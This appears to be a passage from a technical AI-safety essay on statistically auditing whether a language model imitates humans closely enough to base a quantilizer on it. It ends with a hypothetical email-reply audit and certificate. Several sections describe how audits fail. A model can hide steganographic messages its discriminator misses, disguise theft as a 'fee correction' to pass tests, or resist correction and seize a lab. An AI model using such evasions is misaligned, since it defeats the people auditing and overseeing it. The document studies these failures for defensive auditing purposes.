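A kernel is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. A kernel test compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples. Counting repeats is the special case in which identical outputs score 1 and all other pairs score 0. Samples of long replies contain no repeats, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.

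*Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* tests whether companies that sell access to a language model serve the published version, by comparing a sample of replies from each. In simulations with 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate against altered models, such as those with compressed weights or a hidden watermark. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. An auditor could compare people with M in the same way by replacing one of the samples with human replies.

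Such a small sample is enough because the kernel is insensitive to most differences between distributions. Averaged over many pairs, the score depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose people answer "yes thanks" or "no sorry", each half the time, and M answers "yes sorry" or "no thanks", each half the time. Every token has the right frequency at every position, so the kernel distance is zero, although TV is 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance may not separate all distributions, and they discuss kernels that can separate any two, but these may have little power in small samples.

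Later evidence is less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, for a smaller model with compressed weights, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 0.05. It also found that running the same model on different software could produce false results. An auditor who uses such a test on people should therefore report which differences it can detect at the chosen sample size.

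If the auditor has M's probabilities, one human reply per prompt can be enough. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares one reply from the tested system with about 100 from a reference model. If both follow the same distribution, the reply's rank under the reference's probabilities is uniformly distributed. The test would help an auditor who can't ask the same person the same question twice, but it misses any difference that doesn't change the distribution of ranks.

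### Trained discriminators

The auditor can also train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell human outputs from M's, instead of writing the questions. The test class is then every question that the classifier could learn to answer. The auditor trains it on part of the human data and measures its accuracy on the rest. Once trained, the classifier is a single fixed test, so a few thousand fresh samples can confirm an accuracy of 55%. When half the outputs come from each source, an accuracy of 55% implies that TV is at least 0.1.

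A failure to distinguish the outputs proves much less. A large neural network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of adjustable weights. With a billion weights and ε = 0.01, the formula gives more than 10^13 as the number of human samples the auditor needs to rule out every question in the class. Training may also miss a question that would have distinguished the outputs.

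Discriminators can also look at several outputs together, and Livni and Mansour show that this helps. They construct one question about pairs of outputs that, for any class with finite d, can separate some distributions that the class cannot. The repeat test is a simple question of this type. It would expose the model that replays five million stored replies, because 10,000 of its outputs should contain about ten matching pairs, while varied human replies should contain none.

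Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an example in favour of discriminators. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and M can't. A discriminator can tell M from a person by checking whether the grid is a valid solution. M's average loss on human answers doesn't reveal the failure so clearly, because the auditor doesn't know how low a perfect imitator's loss would be.

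Arbital's counterexample uses steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary-looking data. People produce photographs of cat drawings, and M produces similar photographs that contain hidden messages. If the discriminator can't detect the messages, M passes. Training M to give high probability to people's actual photographs penalizes it for always adding a message, so Arbital lists this method as free of the steganography problem. But a model that hides messages in only 1% of its photographs can have a loss just 0.01 nats above the minimum.

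Some people argue that imitation is safe because a discriminator would detect dangerous differences between M and the people it imitates. If those people accept correction and M resists it, for example, M's actions will differ from theirs. A simple discriminator should recognise that people don't seize control of a laboratory by force, although it would have to do so in situations that never came up in training. Detecting subtler plans would require a discriminator that can inspect M's internal states and is at least as capable as M, so that detecting a plan is no harder than devising it. A developer working to a deadline may not have such a discriminator.

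### What an optimizer selects

A quantilizer will often find gaps in the test class even though it doesn't search for them, because an output can score well by doing something that neither the utility function nor the tests measure. Suppose the tests check whether a plan mentions taking customers' money. The imitator that steals in 1% of its plans passes if it calls the theft a "fee correction", and a 0.01-quantilizer built on it can still steal every time.

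If the developer fixes the utility function in advance, the auditor can add the question "Is the utility above t?" for every t. This class of questions has a d of only 1, and about 13 million human samples are enough for the ratio bound with an exception of 10^-5. These questions detect the thefts if they are more profitable than anything people do. They fail if M replaces the best 1% of honest plans with thefts that earn exactly as much, because the distribution of profits is then correct even though the quantilizer steals every time.

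To limit a harm B, the class must include an event E that contains all of B and that people almost never cause. The probability of B under M is then at most H(E) + ε, and the quantilizer multiplies this by at most 1/q. E can be only slightly broader than B. The test "Does the plan take money from any customer's account?" covers the disguised thefts but also ordinary billing. If 2% of human plans include billing, the bound on the quantilizer's theft rate at q = 0.01 is above 1 and therefore useless. To keep the added risk to 0.001 at the same q, H(E) + ε must be at most 10^-5.

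The auditor must also cover harms that nobody has named, and can do so by including every question that a program of up to 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) can answer within a fixed time. There are fewer than 2^8001 such programs, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 28 million human samples are enough to estimate all their answers to within 0.01. The ratio bound with an exception of 10^-5 needs about 4 × 10^9 samples, ignoring constants. Neither number grows with n.

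The auditor would still have to find the program on which H and M differ most, and can't run all 2^8001 programs. Steganography can make this search hard. A kilobyte is enough for a small cipher and a 128-bit key, so the class includes a program that decrypts the photographs and looks for readable text. But an auditor who doesn't know the key would have to try up to 3 × 10^38 keys. A trained discriminator searches the same kind of class much faster, but isn't guaranteed to find the right test.

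Examining the quantilizer's selections is easier, because M's rare errors can be common among them. Reviewers who read a hundred selected plans might recognise the fee correction as theft and add a question about it. The auditor would then need fresh human samples to estimate how often people do the same thing. Reviewers would still miss the hidden messages, even if every selected photograph contained one.

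## A worked audit with 100,000 human samples

This audit and its results are hypothetical. A company has trained a model M to answer everyday email the way people do, including messages from landlords, shops and relatives. The company plans to use M as the base of a 0.01-quantilizer, whose utility function predicts whether the recipient will agree to what the user wants. The auditor has logit access to M and money for about 100,000 usable human replies.

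### Defining H

The auditor defines the population as the US-based adult members of one recruitment platform. The tasks are messages drawn at random from an archive of real email. Each person writes one reply to one message, and M answers messages drawn from the same archive.

Because people and M answer the same mix of messages, the total variation (TV) distance between H and M is the average of the TV distances for each message. If one message in 50 is about a debt, and M answers all of these in ways no person would, the overall TV distance rises by only 0.02.

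Asking each person for one reply makes the samples independent only if each account belongs to a different person acting alone. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms. They found closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination, among 40.8% of participants on Mechanical Turk and none on Prolific. The auditor therefore counts replies from closely related addresses as one sample.

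### Cleaning the human sample

Some of the "human" replies will come from chatbots. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who admitted using one or whose copying and pasting suggested it, and these made up 8% of the group on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a separate group on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, though each group had only about 50 people. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions at one laboratory, though estimates varied by detection method. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text. Of these, 44 had noticed chatbot replies, and six of those 44 had kept them in the data without special treatment.

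Contamination can make a bad imitator look good. Suppose M wrote 8% of the human sample. This lowers the apparent TV only slightly, to 92% of the true one. But every harmful event then occurs in the sample at 8% or more of M's rate, so no event can appear more than 12.5 times as common under M as among people, even if no person would ever cause it. At 83.7% contamination, a true TV of 0.3 looks like 0.05, and no event can appear more than 1.2 times as common under M as among people.

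Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, study an auditor who can check where a sample came from. If the genuine share λ is at least 1/(1 + ε), the auditor can test without any checks, but only with a tolerant test, which needs many more samples. At ε = 0.05 this threshold is 95.2%, so a pool with 8% contamination, which is 92% genuine, falls below it.

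Below the threshold, the auditor can sometimes save checks by focusing on replies that share a category with another reply, since these repeats provide most of the evidence. At ε = 0.1 over 70,000 categories, the auditor needs about 12,000 checks instead of 29,000, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.05 over 60,000 categories, the same formula gives 189,000 checks, which is more than the number of replies, so the auditor might as well check them all. With 250 categories, about 430 checks are enough.

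The company pays for 109,000 replies. At the $1.25 that Xu and Malkin paid for a five-minute survey, this costs about $136,000 before platform fees. An automatic screen for pasted text removes 9,000 replies and leaves 100,000. The screen also excludes people who draft their email in another program, so H becomes the behaviour of people who type into the form.

The auditor then interviews the people who submitted 1,000 randomly chosen replies and finds that a chatbot wrote two of them. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of the remaining sample is contaminated, assuming the interviews correctly identify which replies a chatbot wrote. Xu and Malkin had no such check and couldn't say how many of their flags were correct.

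If 1% of the replies still come from chatbots, they add at most 0.01 to the TV between the sample's source and H. This hardly affects an upper limit on how often people do something, but it can affect a lower limit much more, because those thousand chatbot replies could account for every example of a rare behaviour. The auditor therefore also interviews the writer of every reply that shows one of the harms under test.

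### Fixing the claims

Before opening the human replies, the auditor deposits a dated file with a third party. It contains:

- a rule that sorts replies into 200 categories, such as "agrees to a payment";
- a finer rule with 10,000 categories;
- a list of 20 harms, such as threatening the recipient, impersonating an official or giving away a password, with the program that will detect them.

The program must label human and model replies without knowing which is which.

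The auditor allows a total failure probability of 5% and splits it equally among five tasks, at 1% each: limiting contamination, estimating TV over the 200 categories, testing equality over the 10,000, measuring the human rates of the harms, and measuring M's rates. This is a Bonferroni correction, which Diakonikolas and colleagues give as one reason to study tests with very small failure probabilities. The auditor then splits the 1% for the human rates equally among the 20 harms, so each gets 0.05%, and does the same for M's rates.

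### Comparing the categories

Setting √k/ε² equal to 100,000 at ε = 0.05 gives k = 62,500, so, ignoring constants, the human sample is large enough to test equality over at most about 60,000 categories. Reducing the failure probability from 1/3 to 1% lowers that limit to about 15,000, which is why the finer rule has only 10,000 categories.

The constants matter in a real certificate, because with the factor of 64 that Canonne proved for counting repeats, the guarantee would cover only 15 categories. The auditor can set the rejection threshold by drawing thousands of datasets from M, and can add known differences to some of them to see which differences the test detects. These simulations estimate the false rejection rate accurately, but they don't prove that the test would detect every possible difference.

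M fails the equality test, as almost any trained model would, but the remaining contamination could have caused the failure even if M matched people exactly. Suppose the 10,000 categories are equally common and a thousand chatbot replies fall in only 20 of them. Those replies would add about 25,000 repeats to an expected 500,000, while chance moves the total by only about 700. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot replies resembled one another more than human replies did.

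The 200 categories give a more useful answer. With probability 99%, the observed shares differ from the true ones by a TV of at most

½·√(200/100,000) + √(ln(100)/200,000) = 0.027.

This inequality has explicit constants. The measured TV between the human sample and M is 0.028, with M's shares estimated from ten million draws. Adding 0.027 for chance, 0.010 for contamination and 0.003 for the error in M's shares gives an upper limit of about 0.07.

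That limit applies only to the categories. If a typical reply has 50 tokens with 3 bits each, an equality test over whole replies needs about 1.5 × 10^25 human samples. At 3 bits per token, 62,500 equally likely outcomes correspond to replies of only about five tokens.

### Counting the harms

An event with probability p is absent from all 100,000 replies with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% at p = 3.0 × 10^-5. So if the auditor named a single event in advance and it appears in none of the replies, its human probability is below 3 × 10^-5 with 95% confidence.

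An auditor who also wants a lower limit usually uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which divides the permitted error between the two ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful outputs. The table gives the 95% interval for one event.

| Times seen in 100,000 replies | Human rate per 100,000 | M/H could exceed the measured ratio by a factor of |
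|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that the auditor knows M's rate exactly. Ratio estimates become useful at about ten sightings. If nobody in the sample caused an event, the ratio cannot be bounded unless M's rate is also zero.

Of the 20 harms, 19 never appear in the human sample. The upper limit on the human rate of each of these is 8.4 × 10^-5, including a small allowance for contamination. This is higher than the limit for a single event because all 20 harms share a failure probability of 1%. For the remaining harm, threats, the program finds 46 cases, and interviews confirm that people wrote 40 of them. The human rate of threats is therefore between 2.2 and 6.8 per 10,000.

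The auditor draws ten million replies from M to measure its rates. None of the 19 harms appears, so M commits each of them with probability below 8.3 × 10^-7. M makes 3,000 threats, so its threat rate is at most 3.2 per 10,000, which is 1.5 times the lowest plausible human rate.

These figures count only what the program recognises. If a person had to label every reply, ten million would be far too many, and a small sample would probably show nothing. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that "zero is not a rate". Their method uses the model's logits before and after safety training:

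1. At each token, it reverses the change that safety training made to the log-probabilities, and goes beyond the original model until failures become common.
2. A judge labels up to about a thousand outputs from this altered model.
3. The token probabilities of the failures show how quickly the failure rate changes along this path, which gives an estimate for the real model.

In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method estimated failure rates as low as about 10^-5. An auditor can use these estimates for planning, but they don't provide the upper bound needed for a certificate.

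Nazeri and colleagues instead search through a model's possible continuations of a prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm for that prompt, so an auditor could use it to prove that M is too dangerous, but not that M is safe enough.

### The quantilizer's risk

The quantilizer can multiply M's rate for any event by up to 100. The rate for each of the 19 unseen harms is therefore at most 8.3 × 10^-5, or about one reply in 12,000. The rate for threats is at most 3.2%, although M may well threaten less often than people do. At that maximum rate, the user could send an average of 32 threats in a thousand emails.

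The risk may also be concentrated in a few messages. If M makes threats only when replying to messages about debts, which are one in 50, it does so in up to 1.6% of those replies. Threats could then fill the entire top 1%, and the quantilizer would threaten every debtor or creditor it wrote to. The company should filter threats out of M and repeat the measurement, which requires no new human data.

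None of these limits on named harms uses the human sample. We need that sample to compare M with people and, ideally, to cover harms that nobody has named, but it is far too small for the second purpose. Dividing the TV of 0.07 by q = 0.01 gives a limit of 7 on a probability, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, and this is before allowing for harms that the 200 categories don't separate.

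Even with a perfect imitator (M = H), an event missing from the human sample could still have a probability of 3 × 10^-5, and the quantilizer could cause it in 0.3% of its replies.

### How certificates go wrong

Suppose the auditor had run the equality test on whole replies instead of categories. Long replies almost never repeat, so the test would accept almost any M, and a pass would not show that M is close to human behaviour. The auditor can check for this by testing a spoiled copy of M that discards every reply with an odd number of letters. M and the copy are about 0.5 apart in TV, so they can't both be close to H. If the copy passes too, the first result is not evidence that M is close to H.

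A similar mistake is to call M close to people because a discriminator was right only 50% of the time. An accuracy of a implies that TV is at least 2a − 1, so 50% implies only that TV is at least zero. Human judges are often weak discriminators. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, in *TURING*, measured an accuracy of about 59% on 500 texts, which implies a TV of at least 0.18. Trained classifiers can do much better. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained them on social media replies, with nine language models imitating particular users. Accuracy was at first never below 85%, so TV was at least 0.7. After better prompts and further training, accuracy was still between 75% and 85% for the most humanlike models.

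Pagan and colleagues treat an accuracy near 50% as a sign of successful mimicry, but their results show that a developer can lower a discriminator's accuracy while making the imitation worse in another respect. When they generated 20 replies and kept the one most likely to fool a simpler classifier, the main classifier's accuracy typically fell by another 5 to 10 percentage points. However, the chosen replies were less similar in meaning to what the users had written than replies from a basic prompt were. The best way to check whether lower accuracy reflects better imitation is to train a stronger discriminator, or one that uses different features.

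Even the simplest bound is invalid if the auditor chooses events after seeing the data. Suppose there are 10,000 topics, each of which people mention in 4 of every 100,000 replies. About 180 of them will be missing from the human sample by chance. An auditor who certifies each missing topic as rarer than 3 per 100,000 will be wrong every time. A fresh sample of human replies would reveal the error, because the missing topics would appear at their usual rate. The deposited file prevents this error because everyone can see which events the auditor named in advance.

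The audit covers single replies, but a company might want to extend it to whole conversations. Even a TV of 0.07 over complete replies would allow any change in behaviour after 15 turns, because the differences allowed at each turn add up. This audit gives even less assurance, because the recipient reacts to details that the 200 categories leave out. M's own earlier replies may also lead to situations that people rarely create. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of methods that learn from recorded demonstrations, any general bound on the error must grow in proportion to the number of steps. An auditor who measures the distance separately at each turn would see it rise. Quantilizing each reply separately also applies the factor of 100 at every turn, so a harmful pair of replies that M produces once in a million conversations could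 occur in 1% of them.

The last mistake is to apply the certificate to people other than those sampled. Pagan and colleagues found the same models harder to detect on X than on Bluesky or Reddit, so an imitator's quality depends on whom it imitates. H also changes over time. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people have started using words that chatbots favour. Ignoring constant factors, about 1,400 replies from a new population would be enough to test for a TV of 0.1 over the 200 categories.

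### The certificate

The auditor signs the following statement:

> This certificate covers single replies by M, run with the software and settings listed in the annex, to messages drawn at random from the archive. It compares them with 100,000 replies typed in September 2026 by US members of one recruitment platform. All figures hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, provided that the interviews correctly identified chatbot-written replies. The total variation distance between M and these people, measured over 200 categories fixed in advance, is at most 0.07. A finer test found a difference of unknown size, which may be due to contamination of the human sample. As counted by the detection program, M makes threats in at most 3.2 replies per 10,000, which is at most 1.5 times the human rate, and commits each of the other 19 listed harms in fewer than one reply per million. Averaged over messages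 drawn from the archive in the same way, a 0.01-quantilizer built on M makes threats in at most 3.2% of its replies and commits each of the other listed harms in fewer than one in 10,000. The audit sets no useful limit on the quantilizer's rate of unlisted harms, and it does not cover longer conversations or other populations.
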